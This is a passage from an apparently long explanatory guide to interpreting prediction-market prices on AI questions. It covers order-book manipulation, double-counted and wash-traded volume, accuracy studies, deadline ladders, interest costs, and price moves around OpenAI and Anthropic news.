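| 12 cents | 300 wanted | – |
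| 11 cents | 500 wanted | – |

The best offer to sell is 14 cents and the best offer to buy is 12, so the site displays the midpoint, 13%. A trader who wants it to display 20% first buys every share on sale up to 18 cents, which is 1,200 shares for $193. The cheapest remaining seller wants 21 cents, but the best buyer still offers 12, so the midpoint is only 16.5. She then posts her own offer to buy 100 shares at 19 cents, which requires another $19. The midpoint is now 20, so the site displays 20%.

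She has put up $212, but her expected loss is smaller. If the true chance is 13%, her 1,200 shares are worth $156 on average, so her expected loss on them is $37. A trader can therefore cheaply produce a headline saying that the odds of some AI event have jumped by half.

Other traders can profit by correcting her. One who believes the chance is 13% can accept her offer to buy at 19 cents by buying No at 81 cents, and expects to make 6 cents a share. On 100 shares, that trader ties up $81 until the deadline for an expected profit of $6. Once her offer is gone, the best buyer is back at 12 cents, and new sellers can undercut the one at 21. But somebody has to notice her offer first, and $6 is little incentive to keep watching. If every order were a thousand times larger, the manipulator's expected loss would be $37,000, and the first trader to respond could expect to make $6,000.

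Where the spread is wide, moving the price takes even less money. On November 4, an offer to buy a few Yes shares in Anthropic's $2.00–2.25 trillion band at 11 cents would have raised the midpoint from 7% to 11% without a trade. An offer to sell a few at 3.3 cents would have lowered it to about 3%.

The price of a long-running contract can become harder to move as the contract attracts money. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites evidence that the effect of a given trade on the price in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market fell more than tenfold over the market's ten months. In the contracts Dubach studied, time to the deadline had no detectable effect on depth after he controlled for volume, price and how long each contract had been trading, so a distant deadline doesn't by itself mean that little money stands behind the price.

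Even in a deep market, one trader can supply much of the money. In that same election, a French trader known as Théo had $42 million in bets on a Republican win, spread over four accounts. At one point he held more than 20% of the Yes shares on Donald Trump, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. Trump won, so Théo may have had good reasons for his bets, but a reader could not have learned from the volume figure that so much of the money was his.

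### Double counting

The blockchain records each Polymarket trade twice, once for the trader who accepted an offer and once for those who posted it, so adding up all the records gives roughly double the true volume. Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, found that most public dashboards had made this mistake, showing a $4.13 sale as $8.26. His employer, the investment firm Paradigm, owns a stake in Polymarket's rival Kalshi, but other researchers' totals support his finding. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, counted $60.9 billion of trades from November 2022 to April 2026, and $28.6 billion after dropping the records that name Polymarket's own contracts as a party.

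This error does not affect the figures on Polymarket's website. The company's head of data replied that the site counts only one side of each trade, according to the financial news site Anue. The error therefore matters most when a news story uses third-party figures or compares Polymarket with an exchange that counts differently.

Even without double counting, the volume of a single trade depends on how it is measured. In an example from Slivkoff, a trader sold 10,000 Yes shares at 0.9 cents each and received $90. Some went to a buyer who paid $28. The exchange paired the rest with No shares that another trader was selling, and cancelled each pair for a dollar. The No seller received over 99 cents of each dollar, or $6,781 in total. The volume was $90 by the Yes seller's cash, about $6,810 by the cash of the traders on the other side, and 10,000 by number of shares. Over a month the two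 cash measures are about equal, but on a quiet contract with a very low price they can differ enormously.

The same example shows why volume and open interest move separately. Every trade adds to volume, but open interest rises only when a Yes buyer and a No buyer together create new shares. It falls when a Yes seller and a No seller cancel a pair, and stays the same when one trader sells Yes to another.

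### Wash trades

A wash trade leaves the trader's position unchanged and only inflates volume. Sirolly and colleagues describe two Polymarket accounts, MAY175 and MAY176, that passed 7,291 No shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour in November 2024. The accounts used roughly $7,300 of capital to add more than 650,000 shares to the volume of a contract on the election result in Pennsylvania. They belonged to a group of 200 accounts that traded over 116 million shares, almost entirely with one another, and lost a combined $57.86.

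The likely motive for inflating volume was a free digital token, which traders expected Polymarket to issue and give to active users. The exchange did not check identities, so opening many accounts was easy, and trading was free. Volume is easiest to inflate on contracts with very low prices. At a tenth of a cent per share, $100 buys 100,000 shares, and each resale adds another 100,000 to the displayed volume. Contracts on unlikely AI events are therefore among the cheapest to inflate.

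Wash traders are hard to identify because honest market makers, who earn the spread, also open and close positions all day. Sirolly and colleagues distinguish the two by their trading partners. Their algorithm first scores each account on how consistently it closes its positions. It then recalculates each score as a weighted average of the account's first score and the current scores of everyone it traded with, and repeats this until the scores settle. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that a market maker and a wash trader both start at 0.9. In the first round, the market maker drops to 0.55 because it trades with the public, whose scores average 0.2, while the wash trader stays at 0.9 because it trades with other wash traders who also score 0.9. The algorithm flags trades in which both sides end with high scores.

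By this method, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the share was 45% for sport, 17% for elections, 12% for other politics and 3% for cryptocurrency. The paper gives no comparable figure for AI. It stresses that these are estimates, since nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to test them against. Yash Kanoria, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information.

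Dubach's estimate for early 2026 is much lower: a median of about 1% per contract and a maximum of 22%. He counted only trades between an account and itself, or between two accounts that reversed a trade within minutes. This method would miss longer chains, such as one Sirolly and colleagues found in which 16 accounts passed along 95 shares through 985 trades, so his figures are a minimum. Wash trading may also have declined. Polymarket phased in fees from January to March 2026, which made fake trades cost money, and Qin and Yang found slightly less suspicious trading afterwards.

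One way to spot inflated volume is to compare it with open interest, the number of shares people currently hold. If a contract has traded a million shares but people hold only a few thousand, most of the trading did not produce bets that people kept. Legitimate automated trading can produce the same pattern, so a high ratio of volume to open interest is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the volume is inflated.

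### Whether busier markets are more accurate

No study reports this for AI contracts alone. The available results come mostly from sport, politics and cryptocurrency, and they conflict.

The most favourable evidence for this check comes from *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026). They took the 1,000 Polymarket contracts with the highest volume between January 2024 and March 2026, and analysed 679 that had settled and had a usable price from a week earlier. They ranked these by volume, number of trades and number of traders, and called the top quarter "high attention". A contract passed their test if its price a week before settlement was within 25 points of the outcome (100 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). In the high-attention group, 152 of 171 contracts passed (89%), compared with 363 of the other 508 (71%).

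The test is crude because any price between 25 and 75 cents fails, whatever the outcome. Trump's contract stood at 66.7 cents a week before the 2024 election and counted as a failure, although 67% may have been a sensible forecast. Weighting the contracts by volume reverses the result. About 65% of the volume in the busy group was in contracts that passed, compared with 73% in the quieter group, mainly because the huge election contracts failed. The comparison is also between very busy markets and fairly busy ones, since even the quieter contracts averaged nearly $6 million in volume, about 75 times as much as the AGI contract had in May 2026. AI contracts may be among the 679, but no separate results are reported for them.

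Asterisk's analysis is more relevant because it includes contracts on AI. It covers 6,797 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that its author judged potentially useful. Among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, contracts with higher volume tended to be more accurate. Volume and accuracy were not significantly related for shorter contracts. An AGI contract would be in the longer-lasting group, so its low volume is a reason to doubt its price. But the median contract in the sample had recently drawn about $42,000, so $77,000 was not unusually low for a serious question.

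Larger trades can also come with less accurate prices. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He measured calibration with a slope, which is 1 if prices match how often events happen and above 1 if prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi's political contracts, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single share and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the prices of the large trades were less well calibrated. The pattern was not robust on Polymarket, and in sport and cryptocurrency the size of a trade made almost no difference. Le studied the size of individual trades rather than how heavily a contract is traded, but his results are hard to reconcile with the idea that bigger bets come from better-informed people.

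The slope also rose with the time left, from an average of 0.99 across Le's categories in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before settlement. To correct a price p for a slope b, Le uses p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b), leaving aside any general tilt towards Yes or No. At a slope of 1.32, a price of 13 cents becomes a probability of about 7.5%. Nobody has shown that AI contracts follow this average. Le has no category for AI, and on Polymarket he puts technology launches in an "Other" group excluded from the comparison.

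The most widely reported result is that the biggest exchange, Polymarket, did worst. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) studied more than 2,500 political contracts, none of them about AI, over the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 67% of the contracts on Polymarket predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 93% on PredictIt, a smaller exchange.

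A Kalshi spokesman objected, reasonably, that accuracy should mean calibration. If 100 events are priced at 40% and 40 of them happen, the prices are perfectly calibrated, even though the less likely outcome occurred 40 times. The exchanges also listed different contracts, so Polymarket may have had harder ones. Clinton replied to DL News that accuracy was not really the point of the paper. He put more weight on the findings that exchanges priced the same contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. On 58% of Polymarket's national presidential contracts, a rise one day tended to reverse the next. If traders had mainly been responding to political news, prices on all the exchanges should have moved together. These findings are harder to dismiss than the accuracy result, and they suggest that prices can be noisy even with billions of dollars in volume.

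### When a thin market can be right

A thinly traded market can still be accurate if a few well-informed people watch it. If the traders who post the standing offers adjust them as soon as news arrives, nobody else can profit by taking those offers, and volume stays low because the price is already right. The one-cent spread and $8 of daily trading on the AGI contract are consistent with this, but equally consistent with a buy offer and a sell offer that traders posted and forgot.

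Qin and Yang have some evidence for the optimistic view. Among 1,019 settled Polymarket contracts, those with wider spreads had better (lower) Brier scores. Qin and Yang suggest that niche contracts attract specialists while casual bettors stay away. But they did not identify any specialists, and niche contracts may just have more predictable outcomes. Their data include almost 4,000 science and technology contracts, many of them probably about AI, but they don't report the accuracy of those contracts separately.

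*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the company's own study of its much smaller exchange, reports that prices differed from the actual frequency of events by less than one percentage point on average, over 1,141 settled contracts and 12 years. This shows that a market can do well without billions of dollars. But Hypermind's contracts averaged nearly 900 trades each, so the result is little evidence about markets where only a few shares trade in a day.

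A reader can check whether traders are watching a market by seeing if the standing offers change when relevant news comes out, and if they are replaced after someone takes them. If the offers don't change after a major OpenAI announcement, probably nobody is monitoring them. If they do change, the price deserves more trust than its trading volume suggests, though $37 might still be enough to push it to 20% for an afternoon.

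## Turning prices for several deadlines into a forecast of a date

Most people who look up a market on AGI want to know when AGI will arrive, but a single contract gives a probability for only one deadline. If a contract on an announcement of AGI before 2027 trades at 15%, the chance of an announcement before 2030 could still be 20% or 90%. Forecasting the date requires a probability for every possible deadline. Exchanges often list the same question with several deadlines, and this set of contracts, called a deadline ladder, provides several of those probabilities.

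### Reading a ladder as one forecast

On February 21, 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would come by a given date. A Yes share cost 20 cents for February 28, 63 cents for March 31 and 75 cents for December 31. Traders thought a strike was likely by the end of the year but unlikely within the week, so the 20-cent price alone could have misled someone about whether they expected a strike at all. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) develops a method for separating traders' beliefs about whether an event will happen from their beliefs about when.

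The first step is to make sure that prices never fall as the deadline moves later. A strike by February 28 is also a strike by December 31, so the later date can't have the lower probability. Real prices sometimes break this rule, for instance because one of them is out of date. Isotonic regression replaces the prices with the closest set of numbers that never decrease from one deadline to the next. If the prices were 10, 18, 16 and 30 cents, for example, the 18 and the 16 would both become 17. The correction seldom matters much. A later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days that Fan and colleagues examined.

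The corrected prices then split into two parts:

F(d) = πG(d)

F(d) is the probability that the event happens by deadline d, and π is the corrected price for the last deadline in the ladder, which gives the probability that the event happens by then. If it does, the probability that it happens by d is G(d) = F(d)/π. In the Iran ladder, π was 0.75 and F for February 28 was 0.20, so G for that date was 0.20/0.75, or 27%.

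Fan and colleagues fill in the dates between two deadlines by assuming that an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each day. If the chance that the event hasn't happened is S₁ at one deadline and S₂ at the next, then halfway between them it is S₁ × (S₂/S₁)^½. Nechepurenko uses a similar assumption for single contracts in *ForesightFlow* (2026) and calls it a deliberately weak baseline, because it doesn't account for when in the period the event is likely. It is a reasonable way to join the points, but the curve between them contains no information from traders.

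### How much prices reveal about timing

Fan and colleagues applied the method to 338 Polymarket ladders on geopolitical conflicts, containing 1,551 contracts. They scored each ladder on each day by the base-2 logarithm of the probability its prices implied for the eventual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score lower. Because a logarithm turns the product πG into a sum, the score splits exactly into a part for whether the event happened and a part for when.

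The Iran ladder shows how this works, if we pretend it had only the three deadlines above. Prices implied a 20% chance of a strike by February 28, which scores log₂ 0.20 = −2.32. This score is the sum of two penalties, log₂ 0.75 = −0.42 for doubting that a strike would come and log₂ 0.267 = −1.91 for getting its date wrong. Traders mostly expected a strike but put far too little probability on the right date.

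Fan and colleagues measured how much information prices contained about whether an event would happen and when, comparing prices with a forecast that lacked each kind of information. For whether, the forecast used the rate at which events in other ladders had happened over a similar period, and prices beat it by 0.25 bits per ladder per day. For when, the forecast kept the market's own π but gave every day up to the last deadline the same chance, and prices beat it by only 0.04 bits. About one eighth of the information in prices therefore concerned timing, but this share is uncertain because the confidence interval for the timing gain includes zero.

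Days when π was at least 50% supplied 96% of the timing information. When π was below 20%, prices gave a less accurate forecast of the date than assuming a constant daily chance of the event. Traders seem to learn when an event will happen only after they are fairly sure that it will.

The same pattern appears in individual events. Fan and colleagues collected 208 unscheduled events, such as strikes and ceasefires, and dated each by the first web report that satisfied the contract's rule. One day before that report, 193 of the events had a contract trading, and the busiest contract was priced at 50 cents or more for 109 of them (56%). Prices were on the right side of 50 cents for all 51 scheduled central-bank interest-rate decisions in the comparison group. Polymarket's own accuracy figure can hide such misses, because about three quarters of its Yes/No markets resolve to No, and a low price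 then counts as correct.

Some unscheduled events were much easier to foresee than others. The day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for military strikes. Prices were also too high in some cases and too low in others. On January 14, 2026, the contract on a US strike on Iran by January 31 reached 78 cents, but it resolved to No. The day before the strike happened, the February 28 contract had fallen to 7 cents.

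Even so, a whole ladder gives better warnings than one contract. Fan and colleagues tested warnings that an event would happen within a week, with each method set to catch half of the events. Warnings based on the whole ladder were right 26.5% of the time, compared with 21.1% for those based only on the contract with the nearest suitable deadline. The single contract does worse because its deadline may be several weeks away, so its price includes the chance that the event happens after the week ends.

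None of these ladders was about AI, so extending the results to AI is an inference. A company chooses when to announce AGI, so the announcement may be more like a diplomatic meeting than a surprise attack, and therefore easier to date. But AGI ladders run for years, while the geopolitical deadlines were mostly close. Among events with several deadlines still trading the day before, the furthest deadline was typically about five weeks after the event. Traders who struggle to date a strike next week are unlikely to be able to date an announcement in 2029.

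### Kalshi's ladder on OpenAI and AGI

In early April 2026, Solflare showed Kalshi's contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices already rise with the deadline, so they need no correction. π is 0.44, and G is 0.15/0.44 = 34% for the end of 2026 and 0.26/0.44 = 59% for the end of 2027. The prices therefore imply that if OpenAI announces AGI before 2030, the chance that it does so in 2026 is about one in three.

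| Period | Price for a deadline at its end | Chance that the announcement comes in the period | Yearly rate if it has not come before | Price if every day had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 15% | 15% | 20% | 11% |
| 2027 | 26% | 11% | 13% | 24% |
| 2028 and 2029 | 44% | 18% | 13% | 44% |

The yearly rates come from the chance that OpenAI has not yet made an announcement. That chance falls from 85% at the end of 2026 to 74% a year later, so the rate for 2027 is 1 − 0.74/0.85, or 12.9%. Over the next two years it falls from 74% to 56%, so the rate is 1 − √(0.56/0.74), or 13.0% a year.

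The median is the date by which the chance of an announcement reaches 50%, and here it lies beyond the last deadline. If the rate of 13% a year continues after 2029, the chance of no announcement falls from 56% to 50% in about 0.8 years, which puts the median in October 2030. No trader has bet on that date. It comes from extending the curve past the last price, and it is sensitive to small errors. Solflare shows one percentage per deadline without the spread, so the true value could easily be a few percentage points away. If the last contract had been at 48%, the same calculation would put the median in March 2030. At 40%, it would be September 2031.

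The last column of the table shows the probabilities implied by the 44% alone if every day has the same chance. The actual prices are only about four points higher for 2026 and two points higher for 2027. So the two earlier contracts add little to the last one beyond a slight tilt towards 2026, which could be the usual overpricing of long shots. The geopolitical results are another reason not to put much weight on the tilt, since π was below 50%.

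The prices also don't show how the chance is divided between 2028 and 2029. A rate of 8% in 2028 and 18% in 2029 would fit them just as well as 13% in both years. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up might well prefer the rising rate, and if the rate then stayed at 18%, the median would be earlier, in the summer of 2030.

Prices should fall as time passes without an announcement, so comparing later prices with those from April is not enough to show whether traders have changed their minds. Suppose OpenAI had made no announcement by December 4, 2026, and traders had learned nothing else. At the rates in the table, the contracts should then trade at about 2%, 14% and 35%, down from 15%, 26% and 44%, and the median would move from October 2030 to late 2031. A newspaper could report that traders had pushed back their AGI forecast by a year, although their estimate of the yearly chance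 had not changed. Only prices that differed from 2%, 14% and 35% would need another explanation.

### The cost of waiting for a payout

Locking up money until the deadline can keep a price away from what traders believe. The maximum gap depends on the discount factor D, which is today's value of a dollar paid at the deadline. At 4% annual interest, D for a deadline three years away is 1/1.04³, or 0.889.

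Let D be today's value of a dollar paid when the market resolves. A trader who believes the probability is p values a Yes share at pD, so she buys Yes only if it costs less than that. She values a No share at (1 − p)D, and it costs a dollar minus the price of Yes, so she buys No only if the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − p)D. If the price of Yes is between pD and 1 − (1 − p)D, she has no reason to trade. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) proves an equivalent result.

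With p = 5%, the range runs from 4.4 to 15.5 cents, so the price could be 15 cents even if every trader believed the probability was 5%. The range is always 1 − D wide, here about 11 cents. In this case it extends less than a cent below the trader's belief and more than ten cents above it, because bringing down a price that is too high means buying No shares at 85 or 90 cents each. At p = 95%, the range runs from 84.5 to 95.6 cents, so most of it lies below the trader's belief.

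This pushes the prices of distant events towards 50%, which Page and Clemen show happens under fairly general assumptions about how traders' beliefs vary. In more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets, they found that prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end of a market, but for events further off, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little.

One objection is that traders can sell early instead of waiting. Somebody who buys No at 85 cents can sell if the price reaches 92, perhaps within a week. Page and Clemen's model leaves this out because its traders buy once and hold to the end. But the early seller needs a buyer who will pay 92 cents for a share that pays out in three years, and that buyer also has to decide whether the return is worth the wait. A quick profit is plausible if news is about to change people's minds, but without news the price may not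 move.

A Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 shows how large the effect can be. For months, No shares cost about 96 cents, so Yes appeared to have a chance of around 4%. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that buying No at that price would earn about 4.2% at payout. That is close to an ordinary interest rate, so traders could have paid this price even if they were certain of No.

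Gebele and Matthes then estimated D from Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days, leaving out those that later reversed sharply. For each length of time to settlement, they used prices near the top of the group, reasoning that the remaining gap to a dollar was mostly the cost of waiting. The near-certain side tended to be more underpriced when the wait was longer, and correcting for D removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern. The result was similar when they estimated D from one set of events and tested it on another. However, the prices probably still reflected some real doubt about the outcomes, and if so, Gebele and Matthes overestimated the cost of waiting.

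### Which exchanges pay interest

An exchange can shrink the range by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi does this for all its contracts. In early December 2026 it paid 3.5% a year on both cash and positions, down from 4.05% at launch. Only eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 can earn the interest. Interactive Brokers advertised 3.13% in July 2026 on the market value of its Forecast Contracts.

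Polymarket had a narrower scheme as of March 2026, paying a 4% holding reward on only 13 events, all political. These included the 2028 US presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. No AI contract qualified, so anyone holding a Polymarket contract on AGI received no reward for keeping their money tied up.

The table repeats the earlier example, in which the trader puts the probability at 5% and waits three years, and assumes the trader could earn 4% elsewhere. It subtracts the interest the exchange pays from that 4%, which is accurate enough if the price stays fairly steady.

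| Interest on the position | Prices at which the trader has no reason to trade |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 to 15.5 cents |
| 3.13% | 4.9 to 7.4 cents |
| 3.5% | 4.9 to 6.4 cents |

Kalshi's 3.5% interest removes most of the problem for this trader, and the launch rate of 4.05% would have removed all of it. But this depends on what she could earn elsewhere. If she expects to earn 8% a year in shares, the range even with Kalshi's interest is 4.4 to 16.8 cents, slightly wider than the range without interest for a trader who can earn 4%. People who trade on AI contracts may well expect high returns from AI companies.

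In April, Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2030 was 44%. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere, and who earned no interest on her Kalshi position, would have no reason to trade at that price if she thought the probability was between 35% and 51%. With 3.5% interest on the position, that range narrows to between 43% and 45%. Kalshi's prices for several deadlines are therefore a better basis for forecasting a date than identical prices on Polymarket would be, provided that US traders with enough money set the Kalshi prices.

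The wait for a payout also distorts how prices change from one deadline to the next. If everyone were certain in April 2026 that OpenAI would never announce AGI, Yes could still cost up to 3 cents for a deadline at the end of 2026, 7 cents for 2027 and 14 cents for 2029 on an exchange that paid no interest. These prices would reflect only the interest that traders give up while their money is tied up, even though the smooth rise looks like a forecast.

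### When a payout would be worth less

A problem with some AI contracts is that they pay out in a world where the money would matter less. Human extinction is the extreme case. In a milder case, machines do all the work and goods are so cheap that an extra dollar hardly improves anyone's life.

Suppose that a dollar is worth m times as much to the trader if the event happens as it is if it doesn't. For the trader in the earlier example who feared for her job, m was 1.5. Whatever the value of m, a trader who puts the chance at p breaks even at the price c for which

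c/(1 − c) = m × p/(1 − p)

The odds implied by the price are therefore m times her own odds. If she puts the chance at 20% and m is one half, she breaks even at 11 cents.

Nobody can read m from a price, and the probability inferred from the price depends heavily on the value assumed for m. If m were 0.5 for the typical trader, Kalshi's 44% would correspond to a belief of 61%. If m were 1.5, it would correspond to 34%. For this contract, m is probably close to 1, since an OpenAI announcement would barely change what a dollar buys. The problem is far more serious for contracts on human extinction or on machines replacing all human labour, where a low price is weak evidence that traders think the event unlikely.

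### Testing prices against each other

A reader can check whether related prices are consistent without knowing anything about AI. On any given day, Kalshi's "any company" contract must cost at least as much as its "OpenAI" contract for the same deadline. The difference is the implied chance that another company announces AGI by the deadline and OpenAI does not. If the "any company" contract cost 52 cents and the "OpenAI" contract cost 44, for example, that chance would be 8%.

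The deadlines don't have to match, as long as the broader contract has the later one. "Any company before 2031" must cost at least as much as "OpenAI before 2030", because it allows both more companies and more time. But either "any company before 2028" or "OpenAI before 2030" could reasonably cost more, because the broader contract has the earlier deadline.

The test should use prices at which people can trade, taken at the same moment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trader can buy Yes on "any company" for 40 cents. Somebody is also bidding 46 cents for Yes on "OpenAI", which means that No on "OpenAI" costs 54 cents. The trader can buy the "any company" Yes and the "OpenAI" No for 94 cents. If OpenAI announces AGI, the Yes share pays a dollar. If no company does, the No share pays a dollar. If only another company does, both shares pay. She therefore gets back at least a dollar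 unless the exchange accepts a statement from OpenAI under the OpenAI contract's looser rule but not under the "any company" contract's rule.

This profit may still be too small to attract traders. Six cents on 94 is about 6.4%, or 2.1% a year if the deadline is three years away, which is less than a savings account paying 4%. Without interest on positions, traders have no reason to close such a gap until it exceeds 1 − D, or about 11 cents. On Kalshi, an eligible trader would receive 3.5% a year on top of the 2.1%, which should make the trade worthwhile. A six-cent inconsistency on an exchange that pays no interest may therefore exist only because the deadline is far away. If it persists on an exchange that pays interest, that suggests traders have not noticed it or interpret the two rules differently.

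Passing these tests is only weak evidence that prices are right. Kalshi's April prices of 15%, 26% and 44% are in the correct order, but prices of 1%, 2% and 3% would be too.

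## Tracing how prices on AI questions have moved, and why

A price can change for reasons other than news, though news reports usually attribute the change to the latest headline. Someone with private information may have traded, or a small order may have moved the price because few other orders were open. The exchange may have changed the question's rule, or the deadline may have come closer.

Public news has a known release time and usually moves related contracts together. An insider's trades move the price before the news is public. If someone's trades move the price in a thin order book, the move tends to reverse once other traders notice it. A new rule moves one contract but not similar ones elsewhere. An approaching deadline causes a gradual fall in price that anyone can calculate in advance, so it makes sense to allow for that first.

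### The fall towards a deadline

Under the constant daily chance used earlier to join the deadlines in a ladder, a contract that costs P with T days left should, if the event has not happened, cost this much with t days left:

1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

A contract priced at 30 cents one year before its deadline should fall to 16 cents with six months left and 3 cents with one month left, even though traders still put the yearly chance at 30%.

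The price of Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 drifted down in the spring of 2026. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket trades, listed it at 16% on April 27. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) had it at 14% on May 18, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) had it at 12% on June 3. On June 11, according to Struct, buyers of Yes were paying about 13 cents and sellers were getting about 12.

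| Date in 2026 | Days left | Price | Price at an unchanged daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 27 | 248 | 16 cents | 16.0 cents |
| May 18 | 227 | 14 cents | 14.8 cents |
| June 3 | 211 | 12 cents | 13.8 cents |
| June 11 | 203 | 12.5 cents | 13.3 cents |

The passage of time accounts for 2.7 cents of the 3.5-cent fall. The other 0.8 cents is less than the contract's one-cent spread, so there is little sign that traders became more sceptical.

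The constant-chance formula suits an event that could come on any day, but a model release usually has a likely date. On August 14, 2026, Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) gave OpenAI's next major model a 13% chance of release by August 31, 40% by September 15 and 78% by September 30. Traders therefore thought the second half of September was the most likely time. If August ended with no release and no other news, the September 30 contract should have cost (0.78 − 0.13)/0.87, or 75 cents, whereas the formula would have given 62 cents. When an exchange offers several deadlines, their prices on the starting date give a better baseline than the formula.

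A missed deadline can also send one contract to zero while a contract with a later deadline keeps most of its value. On August 19, Orrery's *Will Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026?* (2026) showed a 74% chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by the end of October. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reported that Kalshi's contract on an IPO announcement by November 1 was near zero for much of October. Kalshi's year-end contract, however, stood at 75% on October 19. The two exchanges' contracts covered different steps, a share sale and an announcement, so the prices are not one series. Still, they suggest that traders expected a delay, which readers could easily miss in a headline about odds "near zero".

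### Executives' remarks and the OpenAI contract

In mid-May, Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) attributed the 86% chance of No partly to the lack of an official claim, a new deal with Microsoft that removed clauses triggered by AGI, and the launch of a business for corporate customers. Polymarket also said that "a deep pool of market participants" informed the odds, but Orrery counted only $10 of trading in the 24 hours to the morning of May 18. The Microsoft deal may well affect whether OpenAI ever announces AGI, but that doesn't show that anyone traded on it.

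The trades listed in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* show that the price then fell from 15 cents to 11 or 12 over about three days to May 20. Most trades were for a few dollars, but one account spent $1,860 on No shares and then another $909. The listed shares and prices imply that one other account took the other side of the entire second purchase, for about $124. Much of the trading was therefore between two accounts, and one buyer of No could have caused the fall of three or four cents without any news.

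The contract's largest swing is harder to explain. Its price ranged from 10 to 33 cents in the 91 days to mid-June. The high probably came in March or early April, since all the readings from late April onwards were 16 cents or lower. An obvious candidate for the cause is a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told the podcaster Lex Fridman in late March, "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*).

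The timing fits, but the contract pays on a statement by OpenAI, which Huang does not speak for. He also defined AGI unusually, as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Kalshi's contract with the same deadline stood at 15% in early April, according to Solflare, so traders there had either ignored the remark or reversed their reaction within about two weeks. If Huang did set off the jump, it most likely went so far because the order book was thin. In mid-May, all the visible offers on Polymarket's contract totaled only about $9,100.

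Traders had a much better reason to react on September 3, when OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations as GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI.

If the daily chance had been the same as in April, the contract would have cost about 8 cents the day before. An announcement by an official representative counts under the rule, so holders of Yes could argue that Brockman had made one, while holders of No could reply that he had given a personal opinion. If the price had then jumped to, say, 30 cents, the jump would mostly have shown how traders expected UMA's voters to rule, and very little about what Astra could do.

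Three days later, Huang wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. A weekly price chart can't separate the effect of his remark from that of Brockman's, though only Brockman's came from OpenAI.

Larger financial markets offer a rough check on whether investors believed any of this. Roytburg reports that on September 8, the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2% and shares of CoreWeave, a data center company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were responding to OpenAI's return to the lead rather than to the arrival of AGI.

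The economist Basil Halperin prefers to watch real interest rates (rates after inflation) because share prices reflect too many other things. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so investors who expected AGI to transform the economy would push rates up sharply. He cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Halperin takes this as a sign of disappointment, but it could also reflect fear, since nervous investors buy Treasury bonds, which lowers yields.

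### Kalshi's any-company contract

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI fell from 30 to 13 cents in April 2026. Little of this fall was due to there being less time left before the deadline. If the deadline was the end of 2026, the passing of a month should have lowered the price only to 27 cents, and with a later deadline the fall should have been smaller.

A general loss of faith in AGI announcements doesn't explain the price change well either. It should have lowered the price of Polymarket's OpenAI contract too, but that contract cost 16 cents on April 27, close to the 15 cents Kalshi's equivalent had cost at the start of the month.

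The 13-cent price is odd because it is lower than the early April prices of all three of Kalshi's OpenAI contracts. The any-company contract should never be cheaper than an OpenAI contract with the same deadline, so either the OpenAI prices had also fallen, the any-company contract had an earlier deadline than all three, or the prices were inconsistent.

The price may have fallen because traders noticed that the any-company rule is stricter about what a company must say, or because a few sellers used up the bids in a thin order book. The sizes of the trades during the fall would help distinguish these explanations. Many separate sellers would suggest a change of opinion, while one or two large orders would suggest a thin market.

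### Leaks, launches and government orders

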